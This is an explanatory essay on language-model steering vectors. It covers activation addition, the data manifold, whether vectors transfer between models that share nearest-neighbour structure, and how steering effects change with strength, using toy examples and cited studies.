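# Steering vectors, off-manifold activations and the limits of neighbourhood agreement between models

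## Steering vectors, the data manifold and comparisons between models

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal state while it is running to change how it behaves. Adding one can make a language model more flattering, more prone to refuse requests or more likely to mention dogs, without retraining. Each vector comes from one network, but different networks often organise the same inputs in similar ways. Several research groups have therefore asked whether a vector found in one network will also work in another, and some have taken the similarity as a reason to expect that it will. However, the similarity concerns how networks process ordinary inputs, and steering can put a network into states that no ordinary input produces.

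### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a series of updates to a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

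An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. The downstream network consists of the later layers, which turn the activation into an output.

Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so adding a steering vector is mechanically easy. Comparing two models is harder because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The seventeenth number in one model's activations may therefore have nothing to do with the seventeenth number in another's, even when both models have the same width.

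### Making and adding a steering vector

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations at one layer for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued the sentence "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love.

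A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with two different answers at the end, one showing the behaviour of interest and one showing its opposite. The steering vector v is a difference of means:

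v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation with its opposite)

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the multiplier α sets its strength. The team did this at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When asked about eating only dessert, the model endorsed the idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the team kept to a limited range. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the common ways to compute a steering vector and adopts the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported.

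Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands. Two prompts that show the behaviour give (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 2), with mean (4, 1, 3). Two that show the opposite give (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 1), with mean (2, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference, v = (2, −1, 2). Now a new prompt arrives, with activation h = (1, 2, 2):

- At α = 1 the steered activation is (3, 1, 4), which happens to be exactly what one of the real prompts produced.
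- At α = 4 it is (9, −2, 10), and none of the prompts produced anything like that. The downstream network will still compute an output from it, as it would from any vector.

α = 4 means little by itself, because the size of the push also depends on the length of v. Here v and h both have length 3, so the push is four times as long as the activation. Strength is more informative when stated relative to the length of the activations. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) expresses it this way, and its main setting adds a vector 12% as long as the activation it modifies.

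Steering vectors are not very reliable, even in the model they come from. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested them on 40 datasets and found that their effect varied widely between inputs. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. If a vector fails on some inputs in a new model, it may have failed on them in the original model too, so the fair comparison is with a native vector, meaning one found in the new model.

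### The data manifold

The activations that natural inputs produce probably occupy a small part of the space available. They are usually pictured as lying in a thin, curved region, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) isolated the part of the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that encodes the years of the twentieth century. They found that the years lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order. In a separate model that converts text to vectors, the names of colours form a loop in the order of the colour wheel.

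They also suggest why the curve should bend. A layer takes its input through linear projections, and a curve that winds through several dimensions lets those projections recover many different functions of the year. If the years lay on a straight line, the projections could recover little more than the year itself.

An activation is off-manifold when it lies away from this region, so that few or no natural inputs produce it. Adding a steering vector can easily move an activation off the manifold. Suppose all natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, and the steering vector is the difference between the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), so v = (−1, 1). Adding all of v to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is on the circle, but adding half of it gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, where there are no natural activations. A steering vector is also the same for every input.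 Adding v to an activation at (0, 1) gives (−1, 2), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any natural activation. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the days of the week on a ring and got unnatural outputs when they steered straight across it.

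How literally to take the manifold is an open question. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope". Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explicitly assume that, with high probability, the activation from an input the model handles well lies within a small distance of some low-dimensional set. They also assume that the downstream network decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from that set. Curves derived from these assumptions fit their steering data closely, which is encouraging, but a curve plotted against steering strength cannot by itself separate the effect of leaving the manifold from the effect of steering more strongly.

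Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, found direct evidence against a smooth manifold in the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. They counted how many tokens lie within a given radius of each token. On a smooth manifold, that count grows with the radius at a steady rate set by the dimension, but they found abrupt changes in the rate in all four models they tested. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) replies that this concerns only the input vectors, and that activations from the first layer onwards do show low dimension. The reply seems fair, but low dimension does not guarantee smoothness, and Robinson and colleagues give a mathematical argument that adding context cannot permanently remove the irregularities.

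The worry about steering requires only that natural inputs leave most of activation space empty and that h + αv sometimes lands in the empty part, so it doesn't depend on activations lying on a smooth manifold.

### Comparing models, and why anyone would move a vector

Because coordinates are arbitrary, researchers compare models through the relations among inputs. For example, they might run a thousand sentences through two models and list, for each sentence, the ten others whose activations lie closest to it in each model. If most sentences have mostly the same ten neighbours in both, the two models share neighbourhoods. Rising agreement of this kind is one of the main grounds for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) summarises as the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow.

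Comparisons between models are of practical interest because tools built on one model's activations may have to be rebuilt for each new model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe this problem for probes, small classifiers that predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether its reply is unsafe. Companies already use probes to catch misuse. A new model may require collecting new labelled activations, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating another probe. Steering vectors require similar work, and their strength also has to be tuned.

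Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, have a further motive. If vectors carry over between models, researchers can use small models for experiments that would take more compute on larger ones. The team transferred a vector from the language model Gemma-2B to the larger Gemma-9B and got text about dogs. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) examines whether a safety-related shift in one image generator's activations means the same thing in another's.

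A steering vector can't simply be copied from one model to another. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, uses a typical procedure for transferring one. Both models process the same harmless inputs, and a linear map is fitted to predict the target model's activations from the source model's. The same map is then applied to the steering vector.

### The inference at issue

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, come close to stating the whole argument. They compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who infer the same concepts from different shadows, and go from there to the idea that one model's steering vectors should work in another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) likewise treats common geometry as the basis for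 moving vectors. Both works go on to test the idea by actually steering, so neither rests on the argument alone. Someone who had only an agreement score would have to reason like this:

1. On natural inputs, the two models have largely the same neighbourhoods.
2. So they represent concepts alike, and a direction that stands for a concept in the source model has a counterpart in the target model.
3. So adding the counterpart to the target model's activations will change its behaviour in the way the original vector changes the source model's.

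Researchers can use natural inputs to test at least part of the claim about shared concepts. Bakker and Louizos described each example by its angular distances to a fixed set of reference examples, trained a probe on those distances in one model and applied it unchanged to others. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their same-model performance above chance. The probes lost almost nothing on a two-choice test of general knowledge but a good deal on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some transfers failed even though a probe trained on the target model could detect the property easily.

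Natural inputs do not test the claim about added vectors, which concerns what the downstream network computes from h + αv. When no natural input produces that activation, it appears in no list of neighbours. Fitting a map between the models does not solve this problem. Bello and colleagues hypothesise that a linear map plus a constant approximately turns source activations into target activations for every input drawn from the kind of data both models were trained on. This hypothesis does not cover activations that no input produces. Behaviour on natural inputs may still be a decent guide if the added vector is small or the resulting activation lies among natural ones, but how often steering meets either condition is an empirical question.

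Reading a concept from an activation is also different from changing behaviour through it. Steering alters the activation, which a probe does not, so the outcome depends on what the later layers do with the change. Wang and colleagues found this difference within a single model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe for emotion worked best at layer 27, but adding a "joy" vector there had no more effect than adding a random one. Spreading the vector over four earlier layers had about 26 times the effect. That figure compares four layers with one. When they tested a single earlier layer, the effect was about seven times as large, but the test used only 30 prompts and the uncertainty range just included zero.

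In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) give cleaner evidence. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features, then ranked the features by their weight in a truthfulness probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe.

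The mismatch also occurs in reverse. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that some vectors made a model carry out a task with over 90% accuracy when added to its activations, yet gave nothing coherent when converted into words through the model's own output layer. So a steering vector might work in two models even if what can be read from their activations differs.

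## What neighbourhood agreement measures and what it leaves undetermined

Researchers usually put a number on shared neighbourhoods with mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. They take one activation for each of n inputs from a chosen layer of models A and B, and list each input's k nearest neighbours in both. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for input i, then

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

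where the bars count the inputs that appear on both lists. Suppose k = 3, and input 1 has neighbours {2, 3, 4} in model A and {2, 3, 7} in model B. Two of the three match, so input 1 scores 2/3. The agreement is the average of these scores over all the inputs.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, took a text about ice climbing from a sample of 2,048 web texts and found its ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of these were also among its ten nearest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours were different, and six of them were also among the ten nearest at layer 40 of the Gemma model. Across 24 language models, layers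 at similar relative depths agreed more than layers at different depths. Two models therefore have a separate agreement score for each pair of layers.

The score also depends on the inputs. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with the version Google trained further to follow instructions. On web text, the two models had similar neighbourhoods at every depth. On prompts that test instruction-following, their neighbourhoods agreed much less in the later layers. A high score on web text could therefore easily mislead someone who wants to steer a chat model.

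### Why neighbours and not distances

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) popularised the score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks converge even when trained on different data and for different purposes. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. The team then compared vision models with language models, using k = 10, by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Language models better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

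They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses every pair of inputs. For each model, CKA takes the table of inner products between all the activations, after centring, and treats it as one long vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two models' vectors:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

CKA showed only a very weak trend. Huh and colleagues considered it too strict, since it also counts how far apart unrelated things are, and two models may not need to agree on the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates. They show that CKA reduces to neighbour overlap when it counts only pairs that are neighbours in both models and treats all of those pairs as equally close.

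Comparing lists of nearest neighbours discards a lot of information. The order of the neighbours does not matter, and distances matter only in determining which inputs are on the list. If the distances from one input to four others are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in model A and 1, 1.1, 50 and 51 in model B, the two nearest neighbours are still the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures of similarity by strength. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on their order, and two that agree on the order must have the same neighbours, but the converse is false in both cases. Any strictly increasing distortion of the distances leaves every list of neighbours unchanged, but it can bring CKA close to zero if the inputs vary along few directions relative to their number. The Platonic hypothesis, in its ideal form, is about agreement on all distances, but its main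 evidence comes from a measure near the bottom of the ranking.

The usual procedure also discards information about length, position and layer, all of which matter to steering. Huh and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before comparing, so the score doesn't depend on how long the activations were. They average a language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption, whereas steering changes activations at individual positions. And they report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which may not include the layer that someone wants to steer. These choices are reasonable for studying convergence.

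### The reassessments of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated how much agreement two unrelated models would show by shuffling which caption went with which image and recomputing the scores. They set the zero point at the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. For neighbour overlap, the average chance score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of the models' width. The chance score for CKA rises with width, so wider models look more alike even when they are unrelated. Taking the best score from many layer pairs inflates the result further, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

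The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs they place near each other, and proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to that claim.

Shi and colleagues dispute the part of this that concerns global geometry. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's activations effectively use, so when the score is a maximum over layers, the layer that uses the most directions tends to determine the correction. If that layer's chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, the correction can reverse a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, although the activations had not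 changed. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend kept its sign. Whether models converge in global geometry therefore remains open, but the finding about neighbours stands.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raised a different problem. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be nearest because the set contains nothing closer. They kept the original items as queries and enlarged the pool in which each model looked for neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, the scores fell steeply:

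| Pool | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With a pool of a million, the trend for better language models to agree more with vision models also disappeared at k = 10. Both the score and the trend remained when k grew with the pool, to a hundredth of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Shi and colleagues note that ten neighbours in a larger pool cover a shorter distance, so at least part of the fall comes from measuring agreement at a finer scale. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that a score means little without the values of k and n.

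You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, kept the lists of neighbours but gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the models disagreed about its distance. After putting the distances in each model on a common scale, they weighted each shared neighbour by

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. A neighbour that is 10% further away in one model counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Over the same 204 kinds of pairing, agreement kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these three settings. The three figures are roughly what one would expect if distances to shared neighbours differed by about 15% on average. That is a real disagreement, though not a wild one. The team also found growing agreement on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins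 all the inputs, and took this as evidence of shared global structure. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links simply join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds less than it seems to.

Most of these results compare images with text, but most proposals to move a steering vector involve two language models, which agree far more. In control experiments by Koepke and colleagues, two OpenLlama models of different sizes had the same nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of inputs, regardless of pool size. Those two models are from the same family, but six language models from several families also ranked the distances between captions of similar images almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models therefore probably share much more structure than coarse categories.

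Even so, the usual score may be too coarse for steering. The prompts in each pair used to build Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector differ only in the final answer, so their activations probably lie much closer together than those of two random web pages. Two models could give web pages the same neighbours and still separate the two answers differently. An agreement score meant for steering should at least include the contrasting prompts among its inputs.

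### Two models that agree perfectly and respond differently

A better choice of inputs, or a stricter measure, can narrow the uncertainty about natural activations. It cannot settle what steering does. To see why, split each model at the layer that supplies the activations. The first part, f, turns an input x into an activation f(x). The downstream network, g, turns that activation into an output. The agreement score depends only on the two lists of activations:

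f_A(x₁), …, f_A(xₙ) and f_B(x₁), …, f_B(xₙ)

The effect of steering is

g(f(x) + αv) − g(f(x))

The effect of steering depends on the downstream network g, but the agreement score does not use g. Replacing g with any other function would therefore leave the score unchanged.

As an extreme case, let an activation be a pair of numbers (h₁, h₂), and let natural inputs produce activations (x, 0) with x between −1 and 1. Model A outputs h₁, and another model with the same activations outputs −h₁. Their neighbourhoods agree perfectly, but adding (0.3, 0) raises Model A's output and lowers the other's. This happens even when natural inputs also produce the steered activation.

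An obvious remedy is to check that the two models also give the same outputs on natural inputs. That check rules out the reversed model, but it doesn't close the gap. Let model B have the same natural activations as model A and output

h₁ + 5·ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On natural inputs h₂ = 0, so the extra term is zero and model B outputs x, exactly as model A does. No test on natural inputs can distinguish the two models. Now steer both with α(0, 1). For an input with x = 0.2, the outputs are:

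| α | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

At α = 1, the models' outputs differ by 2.5 for every natural input, which is more than the whole range of natural outputs. Testing the vector only at α = 0.4, where the models match, would not reveal this difference. Steering along (1, 0) would not reveal it either, because that never changes h₂, so the models match at any strength, even far outside the natural range.

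A stricter similarity score would not help, because the two models have identical activations. Their CKA is 1, and all distances between activations match across the models. The argument also doesn't depend on having two dimensions or on this particular function. Whenever a steered activation lies some distance from every natural one, there are functions that are zero on all the natural activations and arbitrarily large at the steered one. Adding such a function to the downstream network changes the effect of steering without changing the network's behaviour on natural activations.

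The argument does not apply if h + αv lands on an activation that natural inputs produce, because models that share activations and outputs on natural inputs must then give the same steered output. Near natural activations, the outputs can differ, but only by a limited amount. If neither model's output can change by more than L for each unit that the activation moves, then at a distance d from the nearest natural activation the two outputs differ by at most 2Ld. Model B's output can change by about 5.1 per unit, so at α = 1 the bound is about 10, which is not very useful. Using the bound also requires knowing L, which is a property of the downstream network and can't be determined from the agreement score.

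### No map and no unit of strength

Even if the downstream networks responded alike, we would still need to know which direction in the target model corresponds to v and how far to push along it before we could move the vector. The agreement score is a single number and doesn't give the direction or the distance.

Direction is the more familiar problem, because a model's coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose a copy of model A stores −x where the original stores x, and its downstream network flips the sign back. The copy computes the same function and has the same neighbourhoods, but adding (1, 0) raises the original's output and lowers the copy's.

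Fitting a transfer map to paired activations from the same inputs would reveal the flip only if h₂ varied across those inputs, because the data determine the map only in directions where activations vary. In the example, h₂ is zero for every natural input, so any linear map from model A to model B that sends (1, 0) to (1, 0) fits the data perfectly, wherever it sends (0, 1). A common way to break such ties is to choose the smallest map that fits. That map sends (0, 1) to zero, so the transferred vector would have no effect. Real activations probably vary at least slightly in most directions, but where they vary little, the data constrain the map only weakly and its errors can be large.

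The models also have no common unit of steering strength. If we multiply all of model B's activations by ten and divide the weights that act on them by ten, the model computes the same function as before and every list of neighbours is unchanged. But adding (0, 1) now has the effect that adding (0, 0.1) had before, which is too small to reach the threshold. Getting the old difference of 2.5 now requires α = 10.

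Stating strength relative to the typical length of activations corrects for this kind of rescaling, but not for changes that affect some directions more than others. If the threshold in model B were 5 instead of 0.5, the natural activations and their lengths would be the same, but the vector would need to be ten times as strong to have any effect.

### Representation and function in linear networks

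Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the same freedom exists in a whole class of networks, for any training data, so the gap is not just a result of how model B was designed. They studied two-layer linear networks, which multiply an input x by a matrix W₁ to get an activation h = W₁x, then multiply h by a matrix W₂ to get the output.

Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output, so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, gives the same outputs from different activations. This leaves so much freedom that the team could choose a solution whose activations, plotted as points, draw an elephant. Conversely, changing W₂ alone changes the function but not the hidden activations.

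Braun and colleagues also derived a formula for every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. The part that bears most directly on steering is the last term of W₂:

Γ₃(I − HH⁺)

H holds the activations of all the training inputs. I − HH⁺ keeps only the part of an activation orthogonal to all of them, and Γ₃ can be any matrix of the right size. So two networks can have the same activations and outputs on all their training data while their responses to a vector in one of these orthogonal directions differ by any amount. For example, with activations (x, 0), W₂ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (1, 5) both output x. Adding α(0, 1) to the activations makes their outputs differ by 5α, with no threshold that α must first exceed.

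The team found similar freedom in a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. They rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. Because this network is still very small, the result doesn't show how much freedom a large transformer has in practice.

They also tested how well a linear regression could predict one linear network's activations from another's, which is similar to fitting a transfer map. The fit depended mainly on what kind of solution each network had reached, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. A well-fitting map is therefore weak evidence that two networks use their activations in the same way.

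### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

Nobody trains a language model to contain an arbitrary term like 5·ReLU(h₂ − 0.5). Real networks are trained in similar ways, often on similar data, which might give them similar downstream networks as well as similar neighbourhoods. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, so more capable models have less room to differ. They also review experiments in which researchers joined the first part of one network to the last part of another with a simple fitted layer, and the combined network performed well. These experiments test the downstream network, but only on activations that come from natural inputs.

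Work on linear networks makes this objection more precise. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards activations that reflect its task, whereas good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Robustness to weight noise favours solutions in which both the activations and W₂ are small. In those solutions the free term disappears, so W₂ gives no weight to directions that training inputs leave unoccupied. Two such networks would agree on a vector in those directions because neither would respond to it. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, push the same way, because the extra term in model B would increase the penalty without bringing any benefit on natural inputs.

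Shi and colleagues reach a related result for linear autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Two training runs from different random starting points converge to the same geometry if training includes a penalty on the weights, but not without it, even with more data. But when they tested their theory on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, the results contradicted several of its predictions, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on linear models here.

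Idle directions may also be too rare for the penalty to matter much, because a direction that looks empty in a sample of a thousand web texts may be in regular use on other inputs. A language model needs weights to handle code, rare languages and attempts to trick it, and the term in model B might be the part of the network that deals with one of these. The two versions of Gemma-2-9B are similar on web text but differ on instructions, which shows that training can change a model in ways that one set of inputs barely reveals.

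The objection changes what one should expect, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Model B proves that two models can agree perfectly and still respond completely differently to steering, but it doesn't show how often this happens among models that people actually train. If similar data and similar training tend to produce both similar neighbourhoods and similar downstream networks, agreement could predict transfer quite well without causing it. The prediction would be least reliable when the neighbourhoods are similar but the downstream networks differ, for instance when further training has changed the later layers of one model. Finding out whether agreement is useful evidence of transfer requires measuring how similarly real models respond to changes in their activations and how well vectors work after being moved from one model to another.

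## How the effect of a steering vector changes with its strength

The invented model B did not respond to a strength of 0.4 but responded strongly to a strength of 1, so a test at only one strength could easily have been misleading. The same can happen with real models, so researchers steer at many strengths and plot the change in behaviour against strength, which gives a response curve. The curve typically rises and then flattens, and the model's text tends to get worse as the strength increases.

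### Separating preference from competence

It is hard to score a model that has been pushed so far towards cheerfulness that it writes "wonderful wonderful 19%". The vector has had its intended effect in one sense, but the output is useless. Xu and colleagues get around this by preparing two answers to each question and measuring how probable the steered model finds them. If the request is for a restaurant review, one answer praises the restaurant and the other pans it. They assume that each probability is a product of two factors:

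P(positive answer) = P(competent) × P(positive)

P(negative answer) = P(competent) × P(negative)

The last factors in the two lines add up to 1. Dividing the first line by the second therefore cancels competence, and adding the lines cancels preference. Xu and colleagues put both results on a log-odds scale:

preference = log [P(positive answer) / P(negative answer)]

competence = log [S / (1 − S)], where S = P(positive answer) + P(negative answer)

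For example, if the positive and negative answers have probabilities 0.03 and 0.01, preference is log 3, or 1.1, and competence is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.012 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.5 and competence falls to −4.3. The positive answer is now less likely than before, so anyone who tracked only that answer would think the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

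This measure of competence, which Xu and colleagues call utility, is narrow. It measures how much probability the model gives to two particular texts, so a model that switched to a different, good review would score lower. Separating preference from competence also relies on the assumption that the two are independent for a given question.

The team steered layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured preference and competence in each model. They used questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then went through a transition and flattened out. Competence was highest near zero strength, though not always exactly at zero, and declined gradually in both directions before levelling off. Adding a scaled change to the model's weights, instead of a vector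 to its activations, gave similarly shaped curves.

### A formula for the decay

Xu and colleagues explain the bend with their assumption that decoding becomes less reliable away from the data manifold. As α grows, the steered activation moves along a straight line that sooner or later leaves the manifold. A factor D, between 0 and 1, stands for the reliability that remains. With α in place of their symbol m, the formula for positive strengths is

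D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)² / L)^(−p)

Negative strengths have the same formula with their own three parameters, since models are often easier to steer one way than the other.

- α₊ is the strength at which the line is supposed to meet the manifold, and D equals 1 there.
- L sets how far past that point the activation can go. At a distance of √L, D has fallen to 2^(−p). L should be large when the vector runs along the manifold and small when it cuts across.
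- p sets how steeply D falls further out.

The two measured quantities are then

preference = (sα + β) D(α) + b

competence = β′ D(α) + b′

The slope s depends on how well the vector aligns with the direction that represents the concept. β and β′ reflect the unsteered activation, and b and b′ are constant offsets. Strength appears twice in the formula for preference because it raises preference directly and also acts through D, which reduces the effect. Strength affects competence only through D.

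The table shows how the effect changes with steering strength when α₊ = 0, L = 16, s = 1, β = b = 0, β′ = 4 and b′ = −2. These values are illustrative, not fitted. The first three result columns use p = 1/2, and the last shows preference with p = 1.

| α | D | Preference | Competence | Preference if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
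| 4 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 3.58 | −0.21 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 3.88 | −1.03 | 0.94 |

With p = 1/2, increasing α from 8 to 16 raises preference by only 0.3 and lowers competence by 0.8. With p = 1, preference peaks at α = 4 and then falls back towards zero. At large α, preference is roughly proportional to α^(1 − 2p), so it would keep rising for any p below 1/2. The same formula can therefore produce a plateau, a peak or an endless rise, depending on p.

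The formula fits the data very well. Xu and colleagues report that its R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the formula accounts for, exceeds 0.95 in most settings. For steering vectors, R² ranges from 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and from 0.97 to 0.99 for competence.

### Whether leaving the manifold causes the decay

These fits are weaker evidence for the manifold explanation than they look, because Xu and colleagues never measured how far any activation was from the manifold. The distance enters only through α₊ and L, which they chose to make the curve fit. A full preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, or eight if the two halves have to meet at zero, so it could fit many smooth curves that rise and flatten. The explanation also attributes the loss of preference and the loss of competence to the same cause, but the equations use a different version of D for each.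 Fitting both with a single D would have been a harder test.

The team did run one harder test, which was to fit the curves on one set of questions and use them to predict another. The results were mixed. For difference-of-means vectors in Gemma, the predicted preference curve had an R² of 0.99 on power-seeking, 0.75 on AxBench and −0.14 on psychopathy, where a negative value is worse than guessing the average every time. Curves fitted directly to the new questions did well again, with an R² of 0.89 for the psychopathy vector. So the general shape carries over to new questions, but the numbers in the formula sometimes don't, even within one model. (The AxBench test sets had only eight examples per concept, so some of the misses there may be noise.)

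Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't require a manifold. They point to normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales an activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer. With the earlier toy activation h = (1, 2, 2) and steering vector v = (2, −1, 2), the sum at α = 100 is (201, −98, 202), which rescales to about (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). Rescaling v alone gives almost the same result, so hardly anything is left of the prompt. They prove that as α grows without limit, a transformer's output converges to one that depends on v and not on the input. Near that limit, increasing α changes the output very little, so the curve flattens.

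They observed this in practice. At α = 200, the most probable next words under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and under a "medical" vector they included "cardiovascular" and "patients". Across eleven language models, the error in predicting ordinary text rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. The resulting curve resembles Xu and colleagues' competence curve turned upside down.

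Explaining the peak near zero doesn't require a manifold either. If a model already predicts its training text as well as possible, moving its activations in any direction can only make the predictions worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show in a simplified model that the added error is proportional to α² for small α. Their proof assumes perfect training. Real models are not perfectly trained, which may be why weak steering sometimes improves competence slightly.

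The two explanations are compatible. The result about normalisation applies in the limit of very large strengths and doesn't give the strength at which the curve starts to bend, which may well depend on distance from the manifold. Deciding between them requires comparing pushes of the same length that end at different distances from natural activations.

### The linear range

The straight part of the curve is better understood. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in how probable the model takes a concept to be before it has seen any evidence. Examples in the prompt then count as evidence, and the two add up on the log-odds scale:

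log-odds of the behaviour = aα + b + γN^(1 − c)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the model's starting point, a sets the weight of steering, and γ sets the weight of the examples. Because of the exponent, each additional example has less effect than the one before.

When the log-odds of a behaviour rise in a straight line with steering strength, its probability follows an S-shaped curve. If a behaviour starts at 10% and each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds, its probability rises to 45%, 86% and 98% at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. The same vector would seem to do very little in a model that started at 0.1%, where one unit of strength raises the probability only to 0.7%. Two models can therefore have the same slope in log-odds but show very different changes in how often the behaviour occurs.

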